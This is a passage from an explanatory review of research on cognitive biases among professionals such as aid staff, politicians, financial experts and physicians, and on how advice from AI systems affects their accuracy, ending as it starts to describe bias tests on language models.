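Here r₁₂ is the correlation between overconfidence and loss aversion, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with skill. In Stango and Zinman's data, financial knowledge correlated −0.47 with overplacement and 0.26 with loss aversion. Among people with equal financial knowledge, the correlation between overplacement and loss aversion would shrink from −0.33 to about −0.24. By the same calculation, the correlation between overestimation and loss aversion would shrink from −0.18 to about −0.07. Skill may therefore explain most of loss aversion's link with overestimation, but less of its link with overplacement.

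Most of the evidence on whether biases occur together comes from students and the general public, and the pattern could differ among professionals. If a bank hires only people who are good with numbers, its traders will vary less in numeracy than the public does, so correlations that depend on differences in numeracy should be weaker among them. Training could weaken the correlations further if it corrects mistakes about probability but doesn't change attitudes to losses. To find out which of its traders are both overconfident and easily anchored, a bank would have to test them for each bias separately.

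## Are professionals less biased than other people?

A study can show whether bankers or civil servants are more or less biased than other people only if both groups do the same task, and few studies include both. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) cites a review of software engineering experiments in which 60% used students, 22% used professionals and only 14% used both.

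### What a fair comparison needs

Professionals and the comparison group should do the task under the same conditions, with incentives that matter equally to them. Paying everyone the same sum may not achieve this, because a sum that interests a student may not interest a banker. Rank can also be an incentive. *Higher Order Risk Attitudes of Financial Experts* (Bottasso, Duchêne and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues that ranked participants anonymously. Finance professionals who were doing badly took more risk even when the ranking didn't affect their pay, while students responded only when it did.

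If the groups do differ, selection may be the reason, as it may be for the bankers' weaker loss aversion. The best way to separate selection from training is to test people before they enter a profession and again afterwards. *Economic Preferences and Personality Traits Among Finance Professionals and the General Population* (Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Gill and colleagues that tested college students before they entered the profession. Those who went on to careers in finance were already less trustworthy than their peers.

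Most researchers test people only once and adjust for differences in age, gender and education. This can't remove differences that nobody recorded. Adjusting for a variable such as income can also remove part of the profession's own effect, since a banker's high income is partly a result of being a banker.

The choice of task also matters. Abstract gambles test whether professional training carries over to unfamiliar problems, while decisions about a client's portfolio test whether financial advisers have an advantage in their actual work.

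### Framing: aid staff, politicians and intelligence agents

For *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. One question described two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. Some staff read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other staff read about the same treatments in terms of deaths. In that version, 8,000 people would die with the first treatment, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would.

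Only 22% of the aid staff chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, but 65% chose it when they read about deaths. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version of the problem, published in 1981, the figures for students were 28% and 78%. The change in wording therefore raised the share choosing the gamble by 43 percentage points among aid staff and 50 among students.

The comparison is rough, because the students answered decades earlier and the wording was slightly different. The lives-saved version given to aid staff also left out that everyone else would die, so some staff may reasonably have seen the two versions as different problems. Still, the task was close to their work, and the survey overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Adjusting for whether people worked on health did not remove the effect.

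*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) made a more direct comparison by giving the same policy problems to members of parliament (MPs) and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing problem went to 154 MPs and 1,557 citizens. Between 377 and 382 MPs and about 4,400 citizens answered the questions about the loan programme and the economic plans. The detailed results appear in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

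| | MPs | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when options described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when options described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a failing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan labelled as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum that made a two-year wait worthwhile | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

Changing the wording shifted MPs' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MPs were somewhat more willing to gamble in both versions, but that is a difference in attitude to risk, not in susceptibility to framing. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, also found a framing effect among 440 local politicians in the United States.

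In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna and colleagues gave 30 framing problems to intelligence agents, students and older adults who had finished college. The agents showed the largest framing effects and were more confident in their choices than the students. The older adults were generally about as biased as the students, but sometimes more so.

Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that experienced people rely more on the gist of a problem and less on its exact numbers. In the first version, the gist is that one option saves some people and the other may save nobody, which favours the safe option. In the second version, the gist is that some people die under one option and perhaps nobody dies under the other, which favours the gamble. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* supports the theory with evidence that children choose roughly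 according to the average outcome if they can see the odds on a spinner, and that framing effects grow between childhood and adulthood.

An experimental change based on the theory made the students look as biased as the agents, so relying on gist is a plausible cause of framing effects. This doesn't show that intelligence work made the agents more biased, because agencies may recruit people who already think this way.

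### Did politicians fall for sunk costs?

The largest gap between MPs and citizens concerned a loan programme for small businesses. The government had invested $500 million and got back either $450 million or $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million and expected to recover it along with the whole shortfall. MPs were 13 points more likely than citizens to vote for the extra money, a *d* of about 0.4. Sheffer and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that politicians are more prone to the sunk cost fallacy.

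However, voting for the extension isn't necessarily a mistake. If the officials were right, spending $100 million would bring in $150 million when the shortfall was $50 million, and $300 million when it was $200 million. That is a good investment whatever the government spent before. MPs may have trusted the officials more than citizens did.

The size of the past loss is a better test, because people who commit the sunk cost fallacy should be more willing to continue after losing more. Support was slightly lower after the larger loss (81% versus 86% among MPs, and 70% versus 72% among citizens), but neither difference was statistically significant. The larger loss also came with a larger promised return, which should have made the extension more attractive. These results show little sign that past spending influenced either group.

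Sheffer and colleagues also conclude that politicians are more attached to the status quo than citizens are. They described two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit, the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit, and varied which one they presented as current policy. MPs chose the current policy 67% of the time and citizens 64%, but this three-point gap could be due to chance.

MPs did, however, answer the question about waiting more consistently than citizens. People chose between $10 million for a community centre soon and a larger sum in two years. Sheffer and colleagues left out inconsistent answers, such as accepting the wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. This removed about 30% of the MPs and 50% of the citizens. According to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), the MPs answered in face-to-face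 interviews, while the citizens filled in an online survey. This difference may have made the MPs more careful.

### Risk and loss among financial professionals

Holmén and colleagues compared 298 analysts, advisers, traders, fund managers and brokers with 395 people from the rest of the Swedish workforce. Everyone chose one of six options, ranging from a guaranteed 96 kronor to an equal chance of 16 or 240. They then chose from a second set in which every payment was 80 kronor lower, so the riskiest option could lose them 64 kronor. Someone who particularly dislikes losses should choose more cautiously from the second set.

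The finance professionals took more risk, but the difference was small (a correlation of 0.12, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.24). The possibility of a loss affected both groups about equally. This casts some doubt on the idea, based on studies of private bankers and fund managers, that finance professionals are unusually tolerant of losses. But Holmén and colleagues inferred each person's attitude to losses from the difference between two choices. Error in either choice affects the result, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

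Women made up 25% of the finance professionals and 41% of the other workers, and the professionals earned almost twice as much on average. After adjusting for gender, age, income and education, Holmén and colleagues found that the professionals were only slightly more willing to take risks. The unadjusted difference is more useful to a client who wants to know what a typical adviser is like, while the adjusted one is more relevant to whether finance itself attracts or produces risk-takers.

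Bottasso and colleagues found a larger difference. They tested 173 financial experts at a conference in Milan in 2017 and compared them with 3,457 Dutch residents and 109 Dutch students who had done the same tasks in 2010. In five of the tasks, people chose between a coin toss worth 65 or 5 points and a guaranteed sum, which rose from 20 to 40 points across the tasks. The experts took the guaranteed sum 2.4 times out of five on average, compared with 3.2 for the residents and 3.6 for the students. The experts differed from the residents by a *d* of about 0.5 and from the students by about 0.8.

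The experts were playing for four times as much money as the Dutch residents, and 84% of them were men, compared with 48% of the residents. Most of the experts used technical analysis (trying to predict prices from past market data), so they may not be typical of the industry.

Greater willingness to take risks also does not mean less bias. The coin toss pays 35 points on average, so someone who cares only about the average should take the certain sum when it is 40 and refuse it when it is 30 or less. The experts were closer to this standard than the other groups, but a cautious person can reasonably give up some money for certainty. About 10% of both the experts and the Dutch residents refused the certain sum every time, even when it exceeded the coin toss's average payoff.

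The conclusion can depend on the comparison group. Bottasso and colleagues also measured prudence, which here means preferring to face an unavoidable risk when one has more money rather than less. In the version that all three groups completed, experts made 3.7 prudent choices out of five, students 4.5 and Dutch residents 3.4. The experts were significantly less prudent than the students but not significantly different from the general population.

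Earlier studies comparing finance professionals with students also had mixed results. Bottasso and colleagues list some in which professionals were less prone to anchoring and produced smaller price bubbles in an experimental market, and others in which professionals were more overconfident and worse at pricing options.

### Does expertise help with familiar work?

In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked 424 independent German financial advisers and 450 members of the public how much of their retirement savings imaginary clients should put into risky investments. Participants saw 14 details about each client, including age, income, debts and attitude to risk. Nobody earned commission, so the advisers had no financial reason to favour one recommendation over another.

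Professionals and the public both generally recommended less risk for clients who were older, poorer or more cautious, as portfolio theory advises. The professionals responded more strongly than the public to a client's age, investment experience and attitude to risk. But they also responded more strongly to their own attitude to risk and their own income, neither of which should affect their advice. In both groups, people who held riskier portfolios recommended more risk. This could be a bias, or advisers may buy and recommend the same investments because they believe in them.

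Members of the public in the study were unusually well informed, because Rumpf and colleagues accepted only those who answered three finance questions correctly. A comparison with average savers might have shown a bigger advantage for the professionals. The advisers were probably not typical either, since the researchers had written to 10,000 of them.

Researchers have also compared software developers with students on familiar work. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* reports that professionals did not outperform students on a task professionals find particularly stressful. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), practitioners showed more bias than students when discussing how to design software. However, they also made almost twice as many arguments for their solutions, which may have given them more opportunities to show bias.

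The survey of aid staff included a test of how well people read evidence, based on an experiment by Kahan and colleagues. For example, suppose 300 patients use a skin cream, of whom 200 get better and 100 get worse. Among 100 patients who don't use it, 80 get better and 20 get worse. The cream looks effective to anyone who compares the 200 users who got better only with the 80 non-users who got better, or only with the 100 users who got worse. But 67% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 80% of those who didn't.

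Banuri and colleagues gave some staff a table like this about a skin cream, and gave others the same numbers as evidence about whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor. Of those given the skin cream table, 65% read it correctly, compared with 45% of those given the minimum wage table. Staff read the minimum wage data more accurately when it agreed with their views on inequality. When it conflicted with those views, people at either extreme were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people in the middle. Views on inequality made no difference to how people read the skin cream data.

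Staff with degrees in economics or development were more accurate on both topics, but Banuri and colleagues found no sign that the gap between topics was smaller for economists or for specialists in poverty. Training seems to have helped people read the table without protecting them from the effect of their politics. Only staff of the two organisations answered these questions, so the results don't show whether aid staff are more or less prone to this bias than the public.

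### Experience, gender, age, education and country

There is little evidence that professionals become less biased as they gain experience. In Milan, years of experience had no clear relationship with willingness to take risks. Experience also made no significant difference to how the currency traders responded to frequent price updates, and it did not improve the calibration of economic forecasters.

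Age and gender explain little of the difference between politicians and citizens. MPs are older than the average citizen and more often male, but when Sheffer and colleagues compared them with citizens of similar age and the same gender, most of the results barely changed. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* reports no significant relationship between age and the overall size of the framing effect. The wording influenced older people more than younger people only when the stakes were highest. That could be a chance result, because the researchers tested several levels of stakes.

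The evidence on gender and risk is less consistent. Women are more cautious than men in many studies, but the women in Milan took slightly more risk than the men. The study included only 27 women, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Female experts have chosen a mostly male profession, so they may not resemble women in general.

Education improves performance on some tasks, as the aid staff with economics degrees show, but Stango and Zinman found that it is a poor predictor of how biased any one person is.

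Differences between countries can be larger than differences between professionals and the public. In the loan problem, 60% of Canadian citizens voted for the extension, compared with 84% of Israeli citizens. This 24-point gap is almost twice the gap between MPs and citizens. But biases often have the same direction across countries. In 2020 Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. The original results held for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker.

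People also differ greatly within each group. In Sweden, whether someone worked in finance accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in willingness to take risks (0.12 squared). The gap between the Milan experts and the Dutch residents was wider, but the groups still overlapped. If experts and residents were paired at random, the expert would have taken more risks in about 56% of pairs and the resident in 28%, with the rest tied.

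### Why professionals often do no better

Many jobs, unlike weather forecasting, give people little chance to notice their biases. An official who chooses one treatment for an epidemic never sees what the other would have done. The official also sees only one description of the choice, and so cannot tell whether different wording would have changed the decision. This may be why framing effects persist despite years of relevant work, although none of these studies varied how much feedback people received.

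Selection into a profession could reduce a bias or increase it. Holmén and colleagues asked 205 people with experience of hiring in finance why professionals take more risks. The respondents thought that employers' choices, applicants' choices and industry norms all played some part. These are informed opinions, but a recruiter can't easily tell whether a confident trader was already confident when hired or learned confidence from colleagues.

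Accountability might make people more careful, or it might make them defend past decisions. To test this, Sheffer and colleagues told some participants that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote on the loan programme. Support fell from 86% to 81% among MPs, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 72% to 70% among citizens. Imagined scrutiny is weaker than real scrutiny, so this is not strong evidence that accountability has no effect.

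Discussion with colleagues may reduce some biases. Banuri and colleagues tested 81 economists from the UK aid department, first alone and then in pairs. The pairs were 12 points more accurate at reading the table, but the effect of framing did not shrink. The World Bank reports that discussion also eliminated the sunk cost bias in this group. An economist who has calculated the percentages can show a partner the right answer, but neither partner can point to an error in the framing problem if both have seen the same version. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

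Some professionals may do badly in an experiment because it seems artificial. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* argues that a realistic setting matters more than recruiting professionals. This objection is reasonable for experiments that use abstract gambles, but less convincing for the framing studies, in which aid staff and politicians answered questions about public health. Even so, those decisions were hypothetical, and the participants did not have the time or advice they would normally have.

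### The problem of small samples

Professionals are hard to recruit, so many comparisons include too few of them. For example, only 29 Israeli MPs answered the framing problem, too few to show whether they were less biased than Israeli citizens. Changing the wording shifted the MPs' answers by 16 points and the citizens' by 27, but the 95% confidence interval for the MPs runs from roughly −19 to 51 points. The MPs could have been unaffected by the wording or far more affected than the citizens.

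Publication bias also makes large effects from small samples suspect. With 29 people, a framing effect has to reach about 35 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect is 20 points, any significant result will exaggerate it.

Comparing the effect between two groups takes even more people, because each group's effect has its own margin of error. Even with all 154 MPs included, their framing effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 points smaller than the citizens' to 19 points larger. An 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference would require about 650 professionals, even with a very large comparison group. The survey of aid staff was large enough, but it included no members of the public for comparison.

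## How does advice from an AI system change professional judgement?

Talking to colleagues can correct some mistakes. The aid economists, for example, read tables more accurately in pairs. Many professionals now also consult an AI system. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether the advice helps depends on how often it is right and on whether the professional notices when it is wrong.

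### Measuring the effect of advice

In the basic experiment, a professional judges a case alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then judges the case again. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the system made a mistake or because the researchers planted one. The first answer lets researchers distinguish professionals who gave in to bad advice from those who would have been wrong anyway.

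If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who changes an estimate from 100 to 130 after receiving advice of 140 has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

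Unlike a throw of the dice, advice usually contains information, so some movement towards it is sensible. If neither the professional nor the adviser is biased and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

best weight = variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of adviser's errors).

Two equally accurate judges should therefore get equal weight. If the professional's typical error is 15 and the adviser's is 10, the best weight for the advice is 225/(225 + 100), or 0.69. People often give advice less weight than this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although general practitioners in another study moved 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimates of cancer risk.

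If the answers are simply right or wrong, researchers can use two reliance rates instead:

- Adoption of correct advice: when the professional was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the professional switch to the right answer?
- Resistance to wrong advice: when the professional was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the professional keep the right answer?

Ideally, professionals would adopt 100% of the AI's correct advice and resist 100% of its errors. Someone who always copies the AI would have rates of 100% and 0%.

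Professionals can misuse advice in several ways. Anchoring on a suggestion means giving it more weight than its accuracy deserves, even if the final estimate is still far from it. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough, which lowers resistance to wrong advice. Underuse means disregarding good advice, which lowers adoption.

### Dermatologists and an assistant that cites its sources

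In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both reliance rates among 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by an AI assistant called CORA and the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

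The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Overall, they adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. But both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

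| | A citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The gap between 34.8% and 92% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

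The cause is also uncertain, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A passage that discusses the right disease without establishing the right answer may have persuaded physicians to give up a correct one. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see support for it. The questions that drew wrong answers with plausible citations may also have been harder.

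Physicians abandoned a right answer in 23 cases. CORA was wrong in 17 of them, so in the other six the physician must have switched to a wrong answer even though CORA had agreed with the right one. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the improvement may also have come from reconsidering.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested how advice affects numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with predictions from an AI system, an image detector built on a design called FCOS. The system made real mistakes on some images. In both rounds, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

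The AI's help reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own earlier estimate 0.55. Participants also moved towards inaccurate predictions, though less strongly than towards accurate ones. Some movement towards inaccurate predictions was reasonable, because participants could not be sure which ones were inaccurate.

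To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had first been correct switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, a participant who had first been wrong switched to the correct side, also matching the AI. By this standard, the switches towards the AI made more estimates wrong than they corrected, even though the average error fell.

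The AI may not have caused all of these switches. Someone who estimates 26% one day may well estimate 24% two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task alone would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment didn't include one.

Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown. Final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

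More experienced participants seemed to rely less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under five years, five to ten, ten to fifteen, and over fifteen). However, this measure counts any change between the two rounds as some reliance, even a change away from the advice, so experienced pathologists may just have been more consistent from one round to the next. Only two participants had less than five years' experience.

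The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the dermatologists' results. By the same method, the dermatologists' figure would be 2% (17 of 736), although they gave in to wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they could have resisted it (17 of 48). *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists using a system called PulmoFoundation lost accuracy by adopting its errors in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so pathologists who had been right gave in to at least a tenth of its errors.

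### Does training in AI use protect physicians?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

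Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

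The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In the three altered cases, one group received advice favouring the right diagnosis and the other received advice favouring a wrong one, so the 28-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Everyone had also taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the problem, but it can't show whether training reduced it.

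### Good advice that goes unused

In the dermatology study, underuse led to more wrong answers than automation bias did. The physicians failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice 17 times. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. If they had adopted all of its correct advice and resisted all of its errors, their accuracy would have been 94%.

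Wu and colleagues found underuse of AI in a less structured task. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. A panel of specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, as appropriate or harmful. A plan scored well if it included the important actions and avoided inappropriate ones.

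Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored lower than many AI systems alone. Some physicians barely used the assistant, and those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Their plans often left out its good recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added everything the assistant recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers.

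The scoring probably overstates how much the physicians missed, because it was strict about omissions. Many of these concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician may leave out of a written plan because they seem obvious or because someone else will handle them.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians and found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

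One possible reason is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is more accurate than a person. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although it did better than humans overall. According to Medical Economics, this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. A more charitable explanation is that professionals rarely learn how accurate an assistant is. Nobody told the dermatologists whether CORA's answers were right, so they had little basis for giving its advice more weight.

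### Forecasts with an AI assistant

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) reported a more worrying result in the Harvard Business Review article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They showed about 300 managers and executives a share-price chart for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and asked each to forecast the price one month ahead. Some participants then discussed the price in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

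Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

The experiment covered forecasts for only one share, one month ahead. If Nvidia's price had risen more than people expected, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate, and ChatGPT would have looked like the better adviser. The experiment also used a version of ChatGPT that had no current market data and isn't identified in the published accounts. Decimals in a forecast are weak evidence of overconfidence, since a person may copy them from a chatbot.

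Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT projected the past rise into the future and that its detailed, confident answers impressed the executives. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. Alternatively, the executives who talked to peers may have done better because the discussion helped them, not because ChatGPT harmed the others.

A larger experiment had a much more favourable result. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 991 people online to answer six questions about future events. Two groups could each consult a different assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo. One had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The other had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates, the mistake in the taxi problem. A control group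 had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The forecasts of the two groups that used GPT-4-Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of the control group, which used a weaker model. Surprisingly, the deliberately biased assistant helped about as much as the good one, but this result depended on one question with extreme answers. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The participants were not professional forecasters, and the control group's model may have been less useful than an ordinary web search.

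The two experiments are compatible. Six questions are better evidence than one share price, and a short-term share price is among the hardest things to forecast. An assistant that can recall relevant facts will be more useful for some of these questions than for others.

Even if advice helps every individual, it can make a group's average forecast worse, because everyone who follows the same adviser picks up the same error. Suppose 25 analysts make unrelated errors that are typically 10 points in size. Averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error to 10/√25, or 2 points. All of them then consult an AI system with a typical error of 5 points and give its forecast a weight of a half. The typical errors become:

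- for one analyst: √(5² + 2.5²) = 5.6 points
- for the average of all 25: √(1² + 2.5²) = 2.7 points

Advice from an AI system can make each analyst's forecasts more accurate while making the group's average forecast less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research that found this effect. Schoenegger and colleagues also looked for it but did not consistently find it, possibly because people held different conversations with the assistant.

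Better forecasts don't always improve business results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a study of retail demand in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### Can better design prevent misplaced reliance?

Judging a case before seeing the advice is an obvious precaution, but it is not enough. Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but they were more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early. The dermatologists all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The order may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better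 with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive without making people much better at spotting errors. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the AI, led radiologists to defer to its diagnosis faster, whether it was right or wrong. In another study they cite, people trusted an answer more when it came with citations, even when researchers had picked the citations at random.

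Showing the system's confidence could help if the confidence were high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a warning for cases where the search for evidence went badly. Their data include 192 questions for which three physicians each judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support and 65.8% of the others. A warning on the unsupported answers would have caught 13 of CORA's 24 errors but also cast doubt on 25 right answers. The other 11 errors would have carried no warning, which might have made physicians trust them more.

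Beck and colleagues tested several other remedies on 2,784 online workers, who were not specialists in the task. The workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers prepared every figure by hand but told the workers that the figures came from an AI. This let the researchers control the errors, but the results don't apply to any particular model.

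A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so early mistakes didn't make people more cautious. Workers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, perhaps to avoid the extra work. Their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others.

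Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, but they measured attitudes in fewer than half of the workers. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were also wrong, so a worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. Scepticism would be much less useful with an AI that is usually right.

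The type of error affected detection more than any of these conditions did. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, which they could find by comparing two numbers, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Different errors appeared in different tables, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that human review works best when the reviewer can check an answer directly. A citation makes this possible when it leads to the exact figure, rather than just to a source on the right subject.

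### Will the findings hold for newer models?

Most of these experiments used older language models, and the effect of advice depends on how good the model is at the task. In an early experiment with more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 did 40% better at developing a new product but 23% worse at a business problem that involved company data and interviews (Fortune, 2023). A model that could solve the business problem would probably have helped with both.

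AI forecasting has changed even faster. In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than random guessing in a forecasting tournament, according to Schoenegger and colleagues. Several AI systems have now matched the accuracy of superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Nvidia experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a current system and live data.

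Results about how people respond to advice may stay valid for longer, but their practical importance will change as AI errors become rarer. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of the cases that a physician would get right alone, and the physician follows a fifth of those errors. The advice then turns 4% of the physician's right answers into wrong ones. If a better AI is wrong in only 2% of such cases, that figure falls to 1.3%, even if the physician follows two thirds of the errors. Underusing the advice then becomes the more harmful mistake, because more of the advice that physicians ignore is right. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues found that most of the severe errors in AI recommendations were omissions, and a physician who trusts the system may not notice that something is missing.

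## Do AI systems show the same biases?

Professionals who follow an AI system's advice may pick up its biases. To identify those biases, researchers give language models the same kinds of tests they give people.

### Testing a model as if it were a person

A judge who sees the same case twice with different anchors will notice. A language model can start afresh each time, so a researcher can run both versions of a problem many times on one model and compare the averages. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with 30 management problems covering six biases. The two versions of each problem differed in one detail that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each version ten times by choosing an option on a numbered scale. The bias score is

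(average option with the detail − average option without it) / (number of options − 1),

with a positive sign if the shift is in the direction usual among people. If an anchor moves the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16.

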